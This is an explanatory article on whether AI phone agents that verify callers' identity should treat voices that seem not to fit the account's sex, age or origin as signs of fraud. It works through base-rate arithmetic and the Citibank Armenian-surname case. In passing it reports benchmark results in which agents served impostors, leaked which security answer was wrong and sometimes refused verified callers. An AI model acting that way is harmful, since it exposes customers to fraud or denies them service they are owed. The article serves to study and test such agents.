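# Should AI agents that verify identity use demographic expectations about how a customer sounds?

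## How a phone agent checks who is calling

Identity verification on the phone is how a firm decides whether a caller owns the account they want to use. For decades, human staff did this by asking scripted security questions. Firms now also give the task to AI agents, which use a large language model to talk with callers, look up records and carry out requests. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for voice agents, reports that banks route card-service calls through such agents and clinics use them for intake and reminders.

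An agent may register how a caller sounds as well as what they answer. If the voice seems too male, too young or too foreign for the name on the account, a designer, or the model itself, may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud.

Suppose a caller asks a bank's phone agent to send $3,000 to a new payee from the account of Margaret, aged 71. The caller answers every security question correctly, in a low voice that most listeners would take for a man's. The caller may be Margaret, her son, or a thief who bought her details. The bank has her name, title, date of birth and address, but has never recorded her voice.

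### The call from start to finish

Firms run different checks in different orders, but most calls begin with the caller claiming an identity. In the policy Meyer and colleagues wrote for a fictional bank's card agent, the caller first gives the last four digits of a card so that the agent can find the account, then a name and either the address or the phone number on file. The agent may not read anything back until the answers match. If they don't match, it makes no changes and refers the caller to a published phone number. In the benchmark's successor, *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a utility company's agent asks for an account number, a name and a second factor. Its tools enforce the order by blocking customer records until the caller has passed. Unlike a rule in the prompt, which depends on the model following it, this block works whatever the model concludes about the caller.

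The phone line also provides evidence of who is calling, some of it before anyone speaks. A call from Margaret's registered mobile is some evidence that the caller is Margaret, but thieves can fake a number or take one over by persuading the phone company to move it to their own SIM card. NIST, the US standards institute, therefore advises organisations to check for a device swap, a SIM change or a recent transfer of the number before sending a secret code over the phone network.

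The agent then asks security questions and checks one-time codes. The US bank regulators' *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (FFIEC, 2024) uses the standard division of proofs into something you know, something you have and something you are. Margaret's security answers are something she knows. A one-time code sent to her phone tests whether the caller has the phone. Neither is conclusive, because data breaches have exposed customers' details at banks and credit bureaus, and a fraudster can trick a customer into reading out a code. Even a caller who gets everything right may therefore be a fraudster, which is part of the appeal of listening to the voice as well.

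Some firms add speaker verification, in which software compares the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer. NICE CXone's *Voice-Based Caller Authentication in MAX*, a help page for call-centre staff, describes one such product. A customer enrols by talking normally for 10 to 20 seconds, and the system computes a voiceprint, a stored mathematical summary of the voice. On later calls it needs between half a second and three seconds of speech. It then shows staff a graded result, from a high-confidence match to a high-confidence mismatch, and staff follow the firm's own procedures for handling a mismatch. The product ties each voiceprint to a phone number, so a customer who calls from a phone on which someone else has enrolled will fail the check. NIST's current guidelines prohibit biometric comparison by voice, according to its *Change Log*. Margaret never enrolled, so her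 bank has no voiceprint to compare with her voice.

Many firms combine the signals into a risk score, which measures how suspicious the call looks, and weigh it against the request. According to FFIEC, a request's risk depends partly on the amount of money, the sensitivity of the information and whether anyone can reverse the transaction, and controls should be stronger when the risk is higher. The agent accepts a caller with a low score and refuses one with a very high score. For scores in between, it asks for a step-up check, which is an additional proof of identity such as approval in the bank's app. The agent would probably tell Margaret's caller a balance after the security questions alone, but sending $3,000 to a new payee is a reasonable trigger for a step-up check on any account. None of the steps so far uses the pitch of the caller's voice.

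### Two kinds of error

An identity check can turn away a genuine customer (a false refusal) or accept an impostor (a false acceptance). With any check that produces a score, making one error less common makes the other more common. A bank that demands a closer voice match, or a lower risk score, stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers.

In *Inquesto Score*, Baali and Raj (2026) counted how often a phone agent served an impostor and how often it refused the account holder in simulated billing calls. They ran one billing agent in 13 configurations, most of them with different language models, and gave it a speaker-verification tool. They set the tool's threshold so that it accepted the account holder and rejected every impostor in the test, so any error came from how the agent used the tool. Impostors obtained an account change or account details in 40 of 117 calls.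 Agents refused a verified caller twice. Under the protocol, serving an impostor is a critical failure, the worst of five levels, and refusing the account holder is two levels less severe.

An agent can also help a thief even when it correctly refuses a request. Meyer and colleagues found that agents that declined to act for an unverified caller would tell them which answer was wrong.

With results like these, a designer will look for further signs of fraud, and it takes almost no effort to note that a caller's voice seems wrong for the customer's record.

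### What counts as a demographic expectation

A demographic expectation is a belief about how a customer should sound, based on their recorded name, title, sex, age or origin. It affects verification when it leads the agent to treat a caller differently. Such expectations come in two forms, which can occur separately.

A voice-record mismatch occurs when a caller's voice doesn't seem to fit the sex, age or origin that the account record suggests, as in Margaret's call. We can test whether the mismatch affected the agent's decision by changing the record while keeping the voice and answers the same. If the agent would have accepted the same caller on an account for Michael, aged 40, then the mismatch changed the agent's decision.

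An agent uses a group prior when it judges an individual by a belief that people of some origin, sex or age commit fraud more often. The agent expects honest customers in general to sound a certain way or have certain names, and it can become suspicious even when nothing conflicts with the record. Suppose a caller with a Nigerian accent gives correct answers for an account in the name of Margaret Wilson. An agent that grows suspicious may be reacting to a mismatch between the accent and the name. If the account were instead in the name of Chinedu Okafor, there would be no mismatch, and an agent that was still suspicious would be using a group prior. An agent can also apply a group prior based on the surname alone, before the caller has spoken.

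Either form can lower suspicion as well as raise it. An agent that expects Margaret to sound like a woman in her seventies will be less suspicious of a thief who sounds like one.

Speaker verification also uses the voice, but it compares the caller's voice with a voiceprint the customer enrolled earlier. If Margaret had enrolled, her low voice would match her low voiceprint, and changing the title or birth date on her record would not affect the result. Insurers can also compare recordings from different customers' accounts to find one voice behind several of them, a task that *DG^VoiC* (2026) addresses with calls from a real insurance call centre.

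Synthetic speech detection checks whether a machine produced the voice. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that vendors are adding such checks to live calls. A positive result doesn't indicate the caller's sex or age, and as of late 2026 it no longer implies fraud either, because customers can have an assistant call for them. *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one that phones businesses and negotiates bills for its paying subscribers.

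An agent may also consider the caller's situation. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) studies calls in which the sound should change the agent's action. It notes that US guidance on the financial abuse of older people treats a second voice coaching the caller as a red flag. If someone in the background tells Margaret what to say, the real Margaret may be under pressure. The agent should slow down even when it is certain who she is, and it should do so for a caller of any sex or accent.

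### Two hard cases

In one of Mangla's test calls, a caller with a child's voice asks a telephone betting service to put fifty on the home side from the usual account. The correct action is to suspend the bet and verify the caller's age, because British gambling rules require the operator to know that a customer is old enough. The agent is judging age by ear, but the rule applies to every account, regardless of who holds it, and concerns whether this speaker may gamble. An age check on that ground is not a demographic expectation in the sense used here. The agent would be using one if it reasoned that the caller must be an impostor because the account holder is 45 and the caller sounds 10. Either inference would inconvenience an adult with a childlike voice, though that adult could pass an age check.

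The other case is a husband who phones, says he is calling for his wife, and gives her details. His voice does not fit her record, but that does not matter because he has already said he is not the account holder. The agent needs to check whether he has authority to act for her, through a joint account, a power of attorney or her consent. It should make the same check for a daughter who sounds exactly like her mother but says she is the daughter. The agent would be relying on demographic expectations only if it skipped that check because of the daughter's voice, or if it decided that a low-voiced caller who says "I'm Margaret" must be the husband.

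### What the agent can hear

Whether an agent can react to a low voice depends first on its design. In a transcript-based agent, or cascade, one model turns speech into text, a language model reads the text and decides what to do, and another model speaks the reply. In an audio-native agent, the model that decides what to do receives the caller's audio directly. According to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), voice products built on language models passed only text to the model until about 2024. Both designs are now in use, and a product's name doesn't reliably show which one it has. Mangla counts a system as a cascade if it sends a transcript to a text model to decide its actions, whatever its makers call the interface.

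The transcript leaves out much of what can be heard on a call. In Mangla's tests, the speech recogniser dropped 35 of 36 second voices. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) states that a cascade cannot, by construction, act on the voice. A cascade on its own therefore could not detect that Margaret's caller has a low voice.

Audio-native models can often identify a speaker's perceived gender. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that the best of three speech models, Qwen3-Omni, named it correctly in 98.3% of recordings. The model's accuracy on accent was only 25%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In an example from *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), a model was asked for a speaker's gender and answered "male", citing a deep, rich timbre and a low to medium pitch. The speaker was a man, but the same reasoning would give the wrong answer for Margaret.

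### How an expectation gets into the decision

The most direct way to make an agent use demographic expectations is a written rule. A bank might tell its agent to ask further questions whenever the voice does not suit the customer's sex or age. Instructions about the voice do change decisions in some settings. Bartelds and colleagues had four audio-native systems play a bank officer confirming a transfer of $8,400 with a caller who sounded frightened. Three systems approved the transfer in all five runs, and the other did so in four. When the prompt told them to attend to the delivery and not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress or coercion, they escalated the transfer in five, four, four and two of five runs, and each still approved a calm caller in four of five. A looser instruction, simply to notice how the caller sounds, did worse. Under it, GPT Realtime 2 escalated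 the frightened caller and the calm one equally often, in three of five runs each. The samples are tiny, and the test concerned fear rather than sex or age, but the results give a bank some reason to worry about which callers its agent will flag if told to "listen for anything unusual".

A demographic expectation can also come from other software. Some products estimate a caller's age and sex, and a firm can pass the estimate to the agent as a line of text or include it in the risk score. An agent that works from transcripts then has information about a voice it never hears. Mangla tested the effect of such notes using other cues. On calls where the sound should change the action, a text-only model scored 0.34 out of 1. Adding a short note about the sound, such as that the caller seemed sad, raised the score to 0.69, while an irrelevant note of the same length left it at 0.34. Those notes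 were accurate by design, but a line reading "caller: male, about 40" would presumably have a similar influence whether or not it was true.

The remaining way a caller's voice can affect the check is through inferences the model makes without being asked. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, gave eight audio models recordings of men and women speaking the same words and asked which of two terms suited the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant". Gemini Pro 2.5 showed the strongest effect, with the odds of choosing the male-typed occupation about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias, and GPT-4o Audio declined to name a speaker's gender when asked. The experiment establishes only that a voice can influence a model's answer when the prompt never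 mentions sex, not that it would lead a model to refuse a bank transfer.

However, when Bartelds and colleagues had older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child and asked GPT Realtime 2 for the speaker's age, it gave a child's age in all 40 runs. Margaret's pitch may have little effect on models that rely this heavily on the words, unless a rule or a score draws attention to it.

For the same reason, the expectation can remain even when the audio is removed. Holtermann and colleagues repeated their test in text, putting a typically male or female name in front of the same words, and Gemini Pro's odds still shifted by a factor of about 1.3. A transcript-based agent processes the account name along with the caller's grammar, slang and phrasing. It has no access to the low voice of Margaret's caller, but it can still register the word "bro" as unusual for a woman of 71.

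## Is a voice that does not fit the record evidence of fraud?

A voice that does not fit the record is, in principle, evidence of fraud. A thief who has bought a stranger's details may not be the same sex or age as that stranger, while most callers who claim to own an account do own it. A low voice on an account in the name Margaret therefore makes an impostor somewhat more likely. Before acting on that, a bank needs to know how much more likely, and whether it could already tell as much from the phone number or the payment request.

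### Why a bank might want the extra sign

Impostors can often answer security questions correctly. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, analysed 2,490 fraudulent calls to ten financial institutions in its *Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025). The callers passed the security questions 53% of the time on average, and 90% of the time at the worst-hit institution. In one of the report's cases, a known fraudster phoned a large US brokerage several times a day, passed the questions "despite an apparent demographic mismatch", and then started wire transfers, often worth tens of thousands of dollars. The fraudster might not have reached the accounts if someone had acted on the mismatch.

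Security questions are especially weak against relatives, who know the answers. In TechTarget's *Voice biometrics for CX detects customer age, fraud*, an executive at the speech company Nuance said that a client managing retirement funds attributed 30% to 40% of the financial fraud against its account holders to their children or grandchildren. These impostors are a generation or two younger than their victims, so an estimate of the caller's age could in theory expose them.

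An extra check also seems to take little time or money. *The Authentication Gap*, a guide from TransUnion, which sells caller screening, estimates that dropping unnecessary security questions saves about 45 seconds a call and that having a member of staff authenticate a caller costs $1. If the agent responds to a mismatch only by asking for one more proof, the real Margaret loses less than a minute, while a successful thief would cost her $3,000.

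### What vendors have offered

Several companies have sold software that estimates a caller's age or sex, often for other purposes. In 2020 Nuance updated Gatekeeper, its voice security product, to detect callers over 65. Biometric Update's *Nuance updates voice biometric authentication to detect senior callers for fraud protection* describes the feature as protection for older people. The telecoms company Telefónica was the first to use it, to give older callers priority during the pandemic. But a Nuance executive told TechTarget that the same estimate could also warn a firm of a voice-record mismatch, where the caller was "not in the right age category".

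Pindrop (2022) announced estimates of callers' age range and spoken language, which it said could reveal possible account takeovers when combined with other tools. By November 2025, its technology page, *Works like magic, backed by science*, also listed "biological gender". Other vendors have been more direct about comparing the voice with the record. The trade magazine Speech Technology reported that a fraud product from ID R&D estimated age and gender to check them against what the customer had reported. VoxEQ built a product to detect account takeovers based on similar estimates.

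The current status of Nuance's Gatekeeper is unclear. According to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, a consultant believed that Microsoft, which now owns Nuance, had not officially sold Gatekeeper since July 2024, although firms still bought and used it. Resemble AI, which sells a competing product, says in *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* that support ends in December 2025 and June 2026. However, InterVision's *Navigating Nuance’s End-of-Life Announcement* gives those dates for Nuance's speech servers instead.

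Phonexia still sells the underlying technology. Its *Gender Identification* and *Age Estimation* products each need as little as three seconds of speech, and the company markets them for routing calls and sorting recordings. Phonexia's 2026 product page, *Voice Fraud Prevention*, has headings about the caller's sex and age range, but the text under them describes voiceprint matching and deepfake detection.

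Nobody appears to have published a count of the fraud that mismatch alone catches. Pindrop's 2025 report contains dozens of fraud statistics, but its only evidence on mismatch is the brokerage case, in which the fraudster got through. In an announcement carried by ITDigest, VoxEQ claims its age estimates are twice as accurate as the previous best. A bank would need to know what share of impostors the product detects and what share of genuine customers it flags, but the announcement gives neither figure.

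### From a sign to a probability

Without measured rates, an invented example can still show how the quantities interact. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. The base rate, which is the share of all calls that are fraudulent, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the voice does not fit the record in 40% of the fraudulent calls and 2% of the genuine ones.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in fraudulent calls than in genuine ones. Here it is 40% divided by 2%, or 20, which sounds like strong evidence. But the agent has far more genuine callers to be wrong about:

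- Of the 1,000 fraudulent calls, it flags 400.
- Of the 999,000 genuine calls, it flags 19,980.

Precision is the share of flagged calls that are fraudulent, which in this example is 400 out of 20,380, or about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds of fraud before the sign are 1 to 999, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 20 gives about 1 to 50. A caller who shows the sign is therefore still almost certainly genuine.

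An agent that refused every flagged caller would turn away about 50 customers for each impostor it stopped. If it asked flagged callers for one more proof of identity instead, the bank would spend about $51, and callers a total of about 38 minutes, for each fraudulent call it flagged, based on TransUnion's figures. That could be well worth it if the extra check worked.

Another security question would be a poor extra check, since these impostors have already answered several. Approval in the bank's app is harder to fake, but the payment alone is reason enough to ask the caller claiming to be Margaret for that approval, whatever the voice sounds like.

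### Checking the inputs

The assumed 2% mismatch rate among genuine calls is probably too low. *Effect of gender and call duration on customer satisfaction in call center big data* (Llimona, Luque and colleagues, 2015) provides the best available measurement. The Telefónica researchers were studying satisfaction rather than fraud, in about 27,000 calls to a large company in Latin America. They used software to classify each caller's voice as male or female and compared the result with the customer database. Voice and record disagreed in 1,566 of the 8,720 calls they could compare, or 18%.

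Software errors alone don't explain that figure. Four people also listened to 50 of the calls, and their labels matched the database only 81% of the time. Llimona and colleagues concluded that most of the mismatches came from people phoning on a customer's behalf, such as other members of the household. If 19% of genuine calls show a mismatch, the likelihood ratio in the example falls from 20 to about 2. The agent would then flag 189,810 genuine calls to find the same 400 fraudulent ones.

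A bank's rate could well be lower. Some of those callers presumably said they were phoning for a husband or a mother, and a caller who never claims to be the customer does not count as a mismatch here. People may also be less willing to let relatives handle their bank accounts than their phone bills. Still, roughly nine in ten of the mismatches would have to disappear for the rate to fall to 2%.

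Software that judges a caller's sex by voice will also flag some genuine callers by mistake. Llimona and colleagues' classifier identified the speaker's sex correctly in about 94% of cases on a separate set of Spanish phone conversations when it had three minutes of audio, and in about 92% when it had one minute. An agent usually has to verify a caller sooner than that. Suppose the software gets the sex wrong in 6% of calls, for fraudulent and genuine callers alike, and the true mismatch rate among genuine callers is 2%. The agent will then flag nearly 8% of genuine callers, and the likelihood ratio will drop from 20 to about 5.

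Newer models are more accurate. An agent with the 1.7% error rate of the speech model Qwen3-Omni would flag 3.6% of genuine callers, and the likelihood ratio would be about 11.

Human listeners agree closely about whether a voice sounds male or female. On the 50 calls, the four listeners' agreement was 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the software matched their labels 99% of the time. But both figures measure agreement about how a voice sounds, not whether the caller is actually a man or a woman. If all four listeners took Margaret for a man, software that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

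The base rate varies widely between industries. The table below applies the illustrative 40% to the fraud rates Pindrop reported for 2024. It gives the precision when 2% of genuine calls show a mismatch and when 19% do.

| Calls to | Fraudulent calls | True flags per million calls | Precision at 2% | Precision at 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 1 in 127 | 3,150 | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Banks | 1 in 650 | 615 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
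| Illustrative bank | 1 in 1,000 | 400 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Credit unions | 1 in 1,145 | 349 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Brokerages | 1 in 2,233 | 179 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Insurers | 1 in 4,359 | 92 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

These rates are uncertain. VoxEQ's announcement in ITDigest put known fraud at 29,000 of a projected 44 million daily calls to the 15 largest US banks. That is about 1 in 1,500, less than half of Pindrop's rate for banks. Both companies count only fraud that somebody eventually noticed, so the true rates are higher. Nuance's client said that victims often kept quiet about fraud by their own children.

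Fraud has also grown since 2024. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports that fraud with machine-generated voices rose by 1,210% during 2025 and other fraud by 195%, but it gives no new rate per call. If call volumes stayed about the same, those increases would raise Pindrop's overall rate from 1 in 599 to roughly 1 in 200. Precision would then be about 9% under the 2% assumption and 1% under the 19% assumption. A flag is more likely to be correct when fraud is more common, but under both assumptions the great majority of flagged callers would still be genuine.

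The remaining figure, 40%, has no data behind it, but it is a reasonable guess. If half of the targeted accounts belong to women and impostors pick accounts without regard to sex, half of their calls will show a mismatch on sex, whether the impostors are mostly men or mostly women. But in about 10% of the fraudulent calls that Pindrop classified, the real account holder was committing the fraud, so there could be no mismatch. That lowers the expected share to about 45%, and impostors who choose victims of their own sex or disguise their voices would lower it further.

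### Perceived age

Age is harder to hear than sex, though it might seem more useful because a date of birth is usually on file and family fraud tends to cross generations. Security Magazine, in an article on Telefónica's use of the Nuance software, states that people typically can't reliably tell a 50-year-old from a 70-year-old by ear. Margaret's son could easily be 50, so listening for age might not expose him.

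Software may do better, but its makers publish little about how much better. Nuance gave no general accuracy rate for Gatekeeper, but one of the company's executives told TechTarget that age detection was less accurate near the threshold, with "double digit" inaccuracy for customers between 60 and 65. VoxEQ claims to have doubled the previous best accuracy, which is of limited help without knowing how large the remaining error is.

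The same arithmetic applies here. Suppose an age flag appears in half of fraudulent calls and 10% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 5. In the bank with a million calls, the agent flags 500 fraudulent calls and 99,900 genuine ones, so about 0.5% of flagged calls are fraudulent. The bank could reduce false flags by reacting only to very large age gaps, such as a caller who sounds 30 years too young, but it would then miss many of the sons and daughters the check was meant to catch.

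An AI agent may be judging a customer's words rather than her voice, as GPT Realtime 2 did in the tests by Bartelds and colleagues. It could then flag a customer of 71 for her vocabulary.

### What mismatch adds to other signals

The bank always has other signs of fraud besides mismatch, though the example has so far left them out. TransUnion describes a system that sorts calls by device and phone number signals before anyone answers. It lets 75% through with little friction, asks 20% one targeted question, and sends 5% to fraud specialists.

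Balasubramaniyan (2014), in *Lifecycle Of A Phone Fraudster*, reported that audio traces of the caller's device and location had identified over 80% of account-takeover calls, with false positives below 2%. This gives some idea of what a good signal of this kind can do. But Balasubramaniyan runs Pindrop, and impostors have had more than a decade to adjust, so the figure is only an input here.

Suppose the illustrative bank has a device check that flags 80% of fraudulent calls and 2% of genuine ones. It flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent calls. If the bank then flags voice mismatches among the remaining calls, at the original rates of 40% and 2%, it flags 80 more fraudulent calls and 19,580 more genuine ones. That is about 245 genuine calls for each additional fraudulent one, compared with 50 when mismatch was the only sign.

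Mismatch works much better as a second check on calls that already look suspicious. The device check flags 800 fraudulent calls and 19,980 genuine ones. If the bank escalates only those that also show a mismatch, it escalates 320 fraudulent calls and about 400 genuine ones, a precision of 44%. This is the best argument for using mismatch, and it fits Pindrop's advice to use age and language estimates alongside other tools. But if 19% of genuine calls show a mismatch, precision falls to about 8%. The bank would also let through the other 480 fraudulent calls that the device check flagged, unless it checked them some other way.

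The 44% assumes that the two signs are independent among genuine callers and among fraudulent ones, meaning that within each group, a suspicious device makes a mismatch no more likely. Household calls break that assumption. When a daughter phones for her mother from her own mobile, the device is unfamiliar and the voice sounds too young, both for the same innocent reason. Counting the two signs as separate evidence would overstate the case against her.

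Checking whether a voice fits the record could help most with fraud by family members. If Margaret's son calls from her phone, the device check won't flag the call, and his voice may be the only sign that the caller isn't Margaret. Pindrop reports that people who know the victim make 7% of fraudulent calls to insurers. But Margaret's husband would also use her phone when he calls the bank at her request, so the agent can't tell from a man's voice whether the caller is defrauding Margaret or helping her.

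Another argument for treating a mismatch between voice and record as a sign of fraud is that the existing signs are getting weaker. According to TransUnion, impostors are moving from internet phone lines, which firms already treat with suspicion, to the trusted mobile numbers in customers' files. High-risk calls from mobiles rose 41% in 2025. If device checks miss more fraud, there is more that checking for a mismatch could catch.

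Firms can instead look for signs of fraud that don't depend on how a customer is expected to sound. In a credit union case from Pindrop's report, a caller passed the security questions and tried to send $1,900. The caller was using a different phone from the one that received the one-time codes, took 28 seconds to read out the first code, and asked for a bathroom break before giving the second. The caller was a fraudster who was texting the real member to get the codes. An agent could act on the mismatched phone and the long delays with any customer.

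The brokerage fraudster left similar traces. The caller kept changing phone numbers, repeatedly asked for password resets and followed them with large transfers, some of which the firm flagged and rejected. Pindrop does not say whether the mismatch would have identified any call that those patterns missed.

### What happens when impostors adapt

The calculations so far assume that impostors behave as they do when nobody is checking for a mismatch. Once a bank starts checking, they have good reason to change. The easiest response is to choose victims whose records fit the impostor's voice. A man with hundreds of stolen identities can use the men's accounts and pass the women's to a female accomplice.

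Suppose fraudsters adapt, and the share of fraudulent calls with a mismatch halves from 40% to 20%. In the original example, true flags fall from 400 to 200, while false flags stay at 19,980 because genuine customers have no reason to change how they sound. Precision drops to about 1%. If the mismatch rate among genuine callers is really 19%, mismatches are now about equally common in both groups, so a mismatch is practically no evidence of fraud.

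Pindrop notes that impostors also use digital tools to mask their age, gender and accent, which makes inconsistencies with the record harder to spot. In 4,215 confirmed fraud calls to nine financial institutions, it found evidence of voice manipulation in 952, or 23%. That count includes recordings and fully synthetic speech as well as live voices with altered pitch or accent, and it doesn't show how many callers were trying to match a customer's record. In the same report, synthetic and replayed voices account for only 0.9% of confirmed fraud in 2024. If the two samples are comparable, most of the manipulation was probably live alteration.

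Synthetic voices have become more common since then, as Pindrop's 1,210% increase for 2025 indicates. CIO Dive reports that the company drew its figures from more than 50 large US customers. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) covers a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. The figure includes unconfirmed incidents and isn't limited to phone calls.

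An impostor doesn't need to imitate anyone well to pass a mismatch check. Voice cloning, which copies a particular person's voice, matters mainly for speaker verification. A mismatch check on Margaret's account requires only a voice that could belong to a woman of about 71, which a generic synthetic voice can supply. Listening more carefully is unlikely to help. According to Pindrop, citing an academic study, people recognise AI-generated material only about half the time.

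A voice that does fit the record should therefore do little to reassure the agent. In the original example, 60% of fraudulent calls and 98% of genuine ones have a fitting voice, so hearing one cuts the odds of fraud by about two fifths. Once fraudsters adapt, it cuts them by less than a fifth. If the bank skips the app approval whenever the caller's voice fits Margaret's record, a thief with a voice changer can get the $3,000 more easily than if the bank ignored the voice.

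## Names and accents as grounds for suspicion

A mismatch between a caller's voice and the account record is evidence, however weak, about whether the caller is the account holder. An agent would learn nothing about that from a group's fraud rate, even if people with Nigerian names did commit more fraud.

If an account belongs to Chinedu Okafor, the agent sees that name whether the caller is Okafor or a thief. The name would raise the odds of an impostor only if thieves targeted Nigerian names more than others, and the agent would then be suspecting Okafor for being a likely victim. A belief that people called Okafor cheat banks doesn't help either, because it concerns what the real customer might do, while the agent is trying to find out whether the caller is the real customer.

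A group prior can even make an agent suspicious of an accent that is evidence the caller is genuine. Suppose half of the genuine callers on accounts like Okafor's have a Nigerian accent, and 5% of the impostors who try those accounts do. Hearing the accent then cuts the odds that the caller is an impostor to a tenth of what they were. A bank shouldn't rely on that, since an impostor can fake an accent, but an agent that became more suspicious on hearing it would judge callers less accurately.

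One established way that banks use names as warnings is sanctions screening, in which they compare their customers with lists of particular people they may not serve. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) explains that almost all the alerts are false, partly because many people share common names, and that an analyst clears each one by comparing details such as the date of birth. A customer suspected because of an Armenian or Nigerian surname can't be cleared this way, because there is no particular person whose details can be compared with theirs.

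### The Citi case

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2023) that Citibank staff treated Armenian surnames as a sign of fraud from at least 2015 to 2021. Citibank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The staff worked in the unit that issues credit cards for shops such as Home Depot and Best Buy, and reviewed some applications by hand.

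Reviewers looked for surnames ending in -ian or -yan, especially with an address in or around Glendale, California, where about 15% of Armenian Americans live, according to the CFPB's announcement. The surname and address were proxies, or stand-ins, for national origin, a protected characteristic. Reviewers thought these applicants were likely to "bust out", meaning run up large charges and then leave the country or otherwise not pay, and some staff called them "Armenian bad guys".

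Reviewers rejected many of these applicants and offered others worse terms. They also demanded proof of income or assets, put holds on accounts, and referred people to the fraud unit, which could freeze or close an account. Employees who failed to spot and deny such an application faced corrective action that could affect their pay.

Supervisors told staff not to discuss this in writing or on recorded phone lines, but some did. In 2016 an employee messaged a colleague, "been a while since I declined for possible credit abuse/YAN", and asked for reasons to use. The colleague suggested several, and one second later the employee replied that the application was "declined due to possible credit abuse". In 2018 another employee asked managers how to document denials, since staff couldn't tell customers that Glendale was the reason.

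The CFPB concluded that Citi had violated US lending law and ordered it to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million for affected applicants. Citi also had to check these decisions statistically for discrimination at least once a year. The order was due to last until November 2028.

The CFPB, by then under new leadership, ended the consent order on October 16, 2025. Its stated reason, in *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025), was that Citi had "fulfilled certain obligations", including paying the penalty, compensating applicants and taking steps to prevent further violations. ANCA-WR, an Armenian American campaign group, objected that complaints of unfair treatment by banks had continued into 2025. In *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination* (2026), published by the Office of Senator Schiff, eight members of Congress asked which obligations Citi had not fulfilled. Banking Dive reported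 that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, replied in May 2026 that there were none.

Vought also disputed how far the practice had gone. He blamed "rogue conduct by a few underwriters at one location", whom Citi fired after learning of it in July 2020, and said the effect was too small for any statistical analysis to detect. The same agency's 2023 order reports a statistically significant gap in denials between these applicants and similar ones. It doesn't give the size of the gap, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate. But nobody seems to dispute that some staff judged people by their surnames, and Citi has apologised for it.

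Citi said a few employees had been trying to stop a "well-documented Armenian fraud ring", according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends consent order against Citibank over Armenian discrimination allegations* (2025). Even if the ring was real and large enough to send in 100 of every 10,000 applications with these surnames, rejecting all 10,000 to stop it would turn away 99 honest applicants for every fraudulent one. Reviewers could instead have looked for details that linked the ring's applications, such as a shared phone number or employer.

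The surname endings were also a poor guide to who was Armenian. Citi sent compensation to 573 people, and Vought wrote that more than 100 of them were not Armenian, including people called Christian or Bryan. Vought argued that the practice had never affected these people. That may be right, since a human reviewer would probably not take a Bryan for an Armenian, but software that checked only the last three letters of a surname would flag them all.

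### How suspicion produces its own evidence

Citi's reviewers falsely recorded "possible credit abuse" as the reason for rejecting people with Armenian names, so anyone who later searched the files for that phrase would have found those names. Even accurate records can mislead in a similar way, because a bank's records contain only the fraud that someone found, and staff find more of it where they look harder.

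Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 10,000 belong to customers whose surnames its staff distrust. In each group, 1% of the accounts are fraudulent. Staff check half of the distrusted accounts and 5% of the others, chosen at random, and recognise every fraud they check.

| | Distrusted surnames | Other surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Fraudulent accounts | 100 | 900 |
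| Accounts checked | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 45 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Frauds found per 100 checks | 1 | 1 |

The records now show ten times as much fraud among the distrusted surnames, although the true rates are equal. A model trained on those records will learn the tenfold difference as if it were real. Removing surnames from the data may not prevent this, because an address in a place like Glendale carries some of the same information.

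If the bank divides next year's 9,500 checks in proportion to the fraud it found, it will again make 5,000 checks on one group and 4,500 on the other, and find 50 and 45 frauds. These results will give it no reason to change the split. If it makes all 9,500 checks on the group with the higher recorded rate, it will find 95 frauds there, and its records will make it look as if only people with distrusted surnames commit fraud. Either way it catches 95 frauds, the number it would expect from checking accounts at random.

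The bank could discover the mistake by comparing how many frauds it finds per check, which is the same for both groups. But that comparison works only if reviewers label cases correctly. Suppose they wrongly record "possible credit abuse" against 2% of the honest customers they check in the distrusted group, and against nobody in the other. That adds 99 false cases to the 50 real ones. Checks on distrusted surnames now appear to find fraud about 3% of the time, against 1% for everyone else, so the extra scrutiny looks justified.

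The distortion is smaller when fraud comes to light without a check. If complaints and unpaid bills reveal half of the fraud in accounts staff never checked, the recorded rates become 0.75% and about 0.53%, and the gap shrinks from tenfold to 1.4-fold. Thefts from existing accounts often come to light this way, because a customer who loses $3,000 tends to complain.

A phone agent's refusals are harder to correct. A genuine customer who fails the check and gives up can leave the same record as a thief who gives up. If the bank counts both as prevented fraud, an agent that refuses more Nigerian callers will appear to have prevented more fraud, which will make its refusals look justified.

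### How much people hear in "hello"

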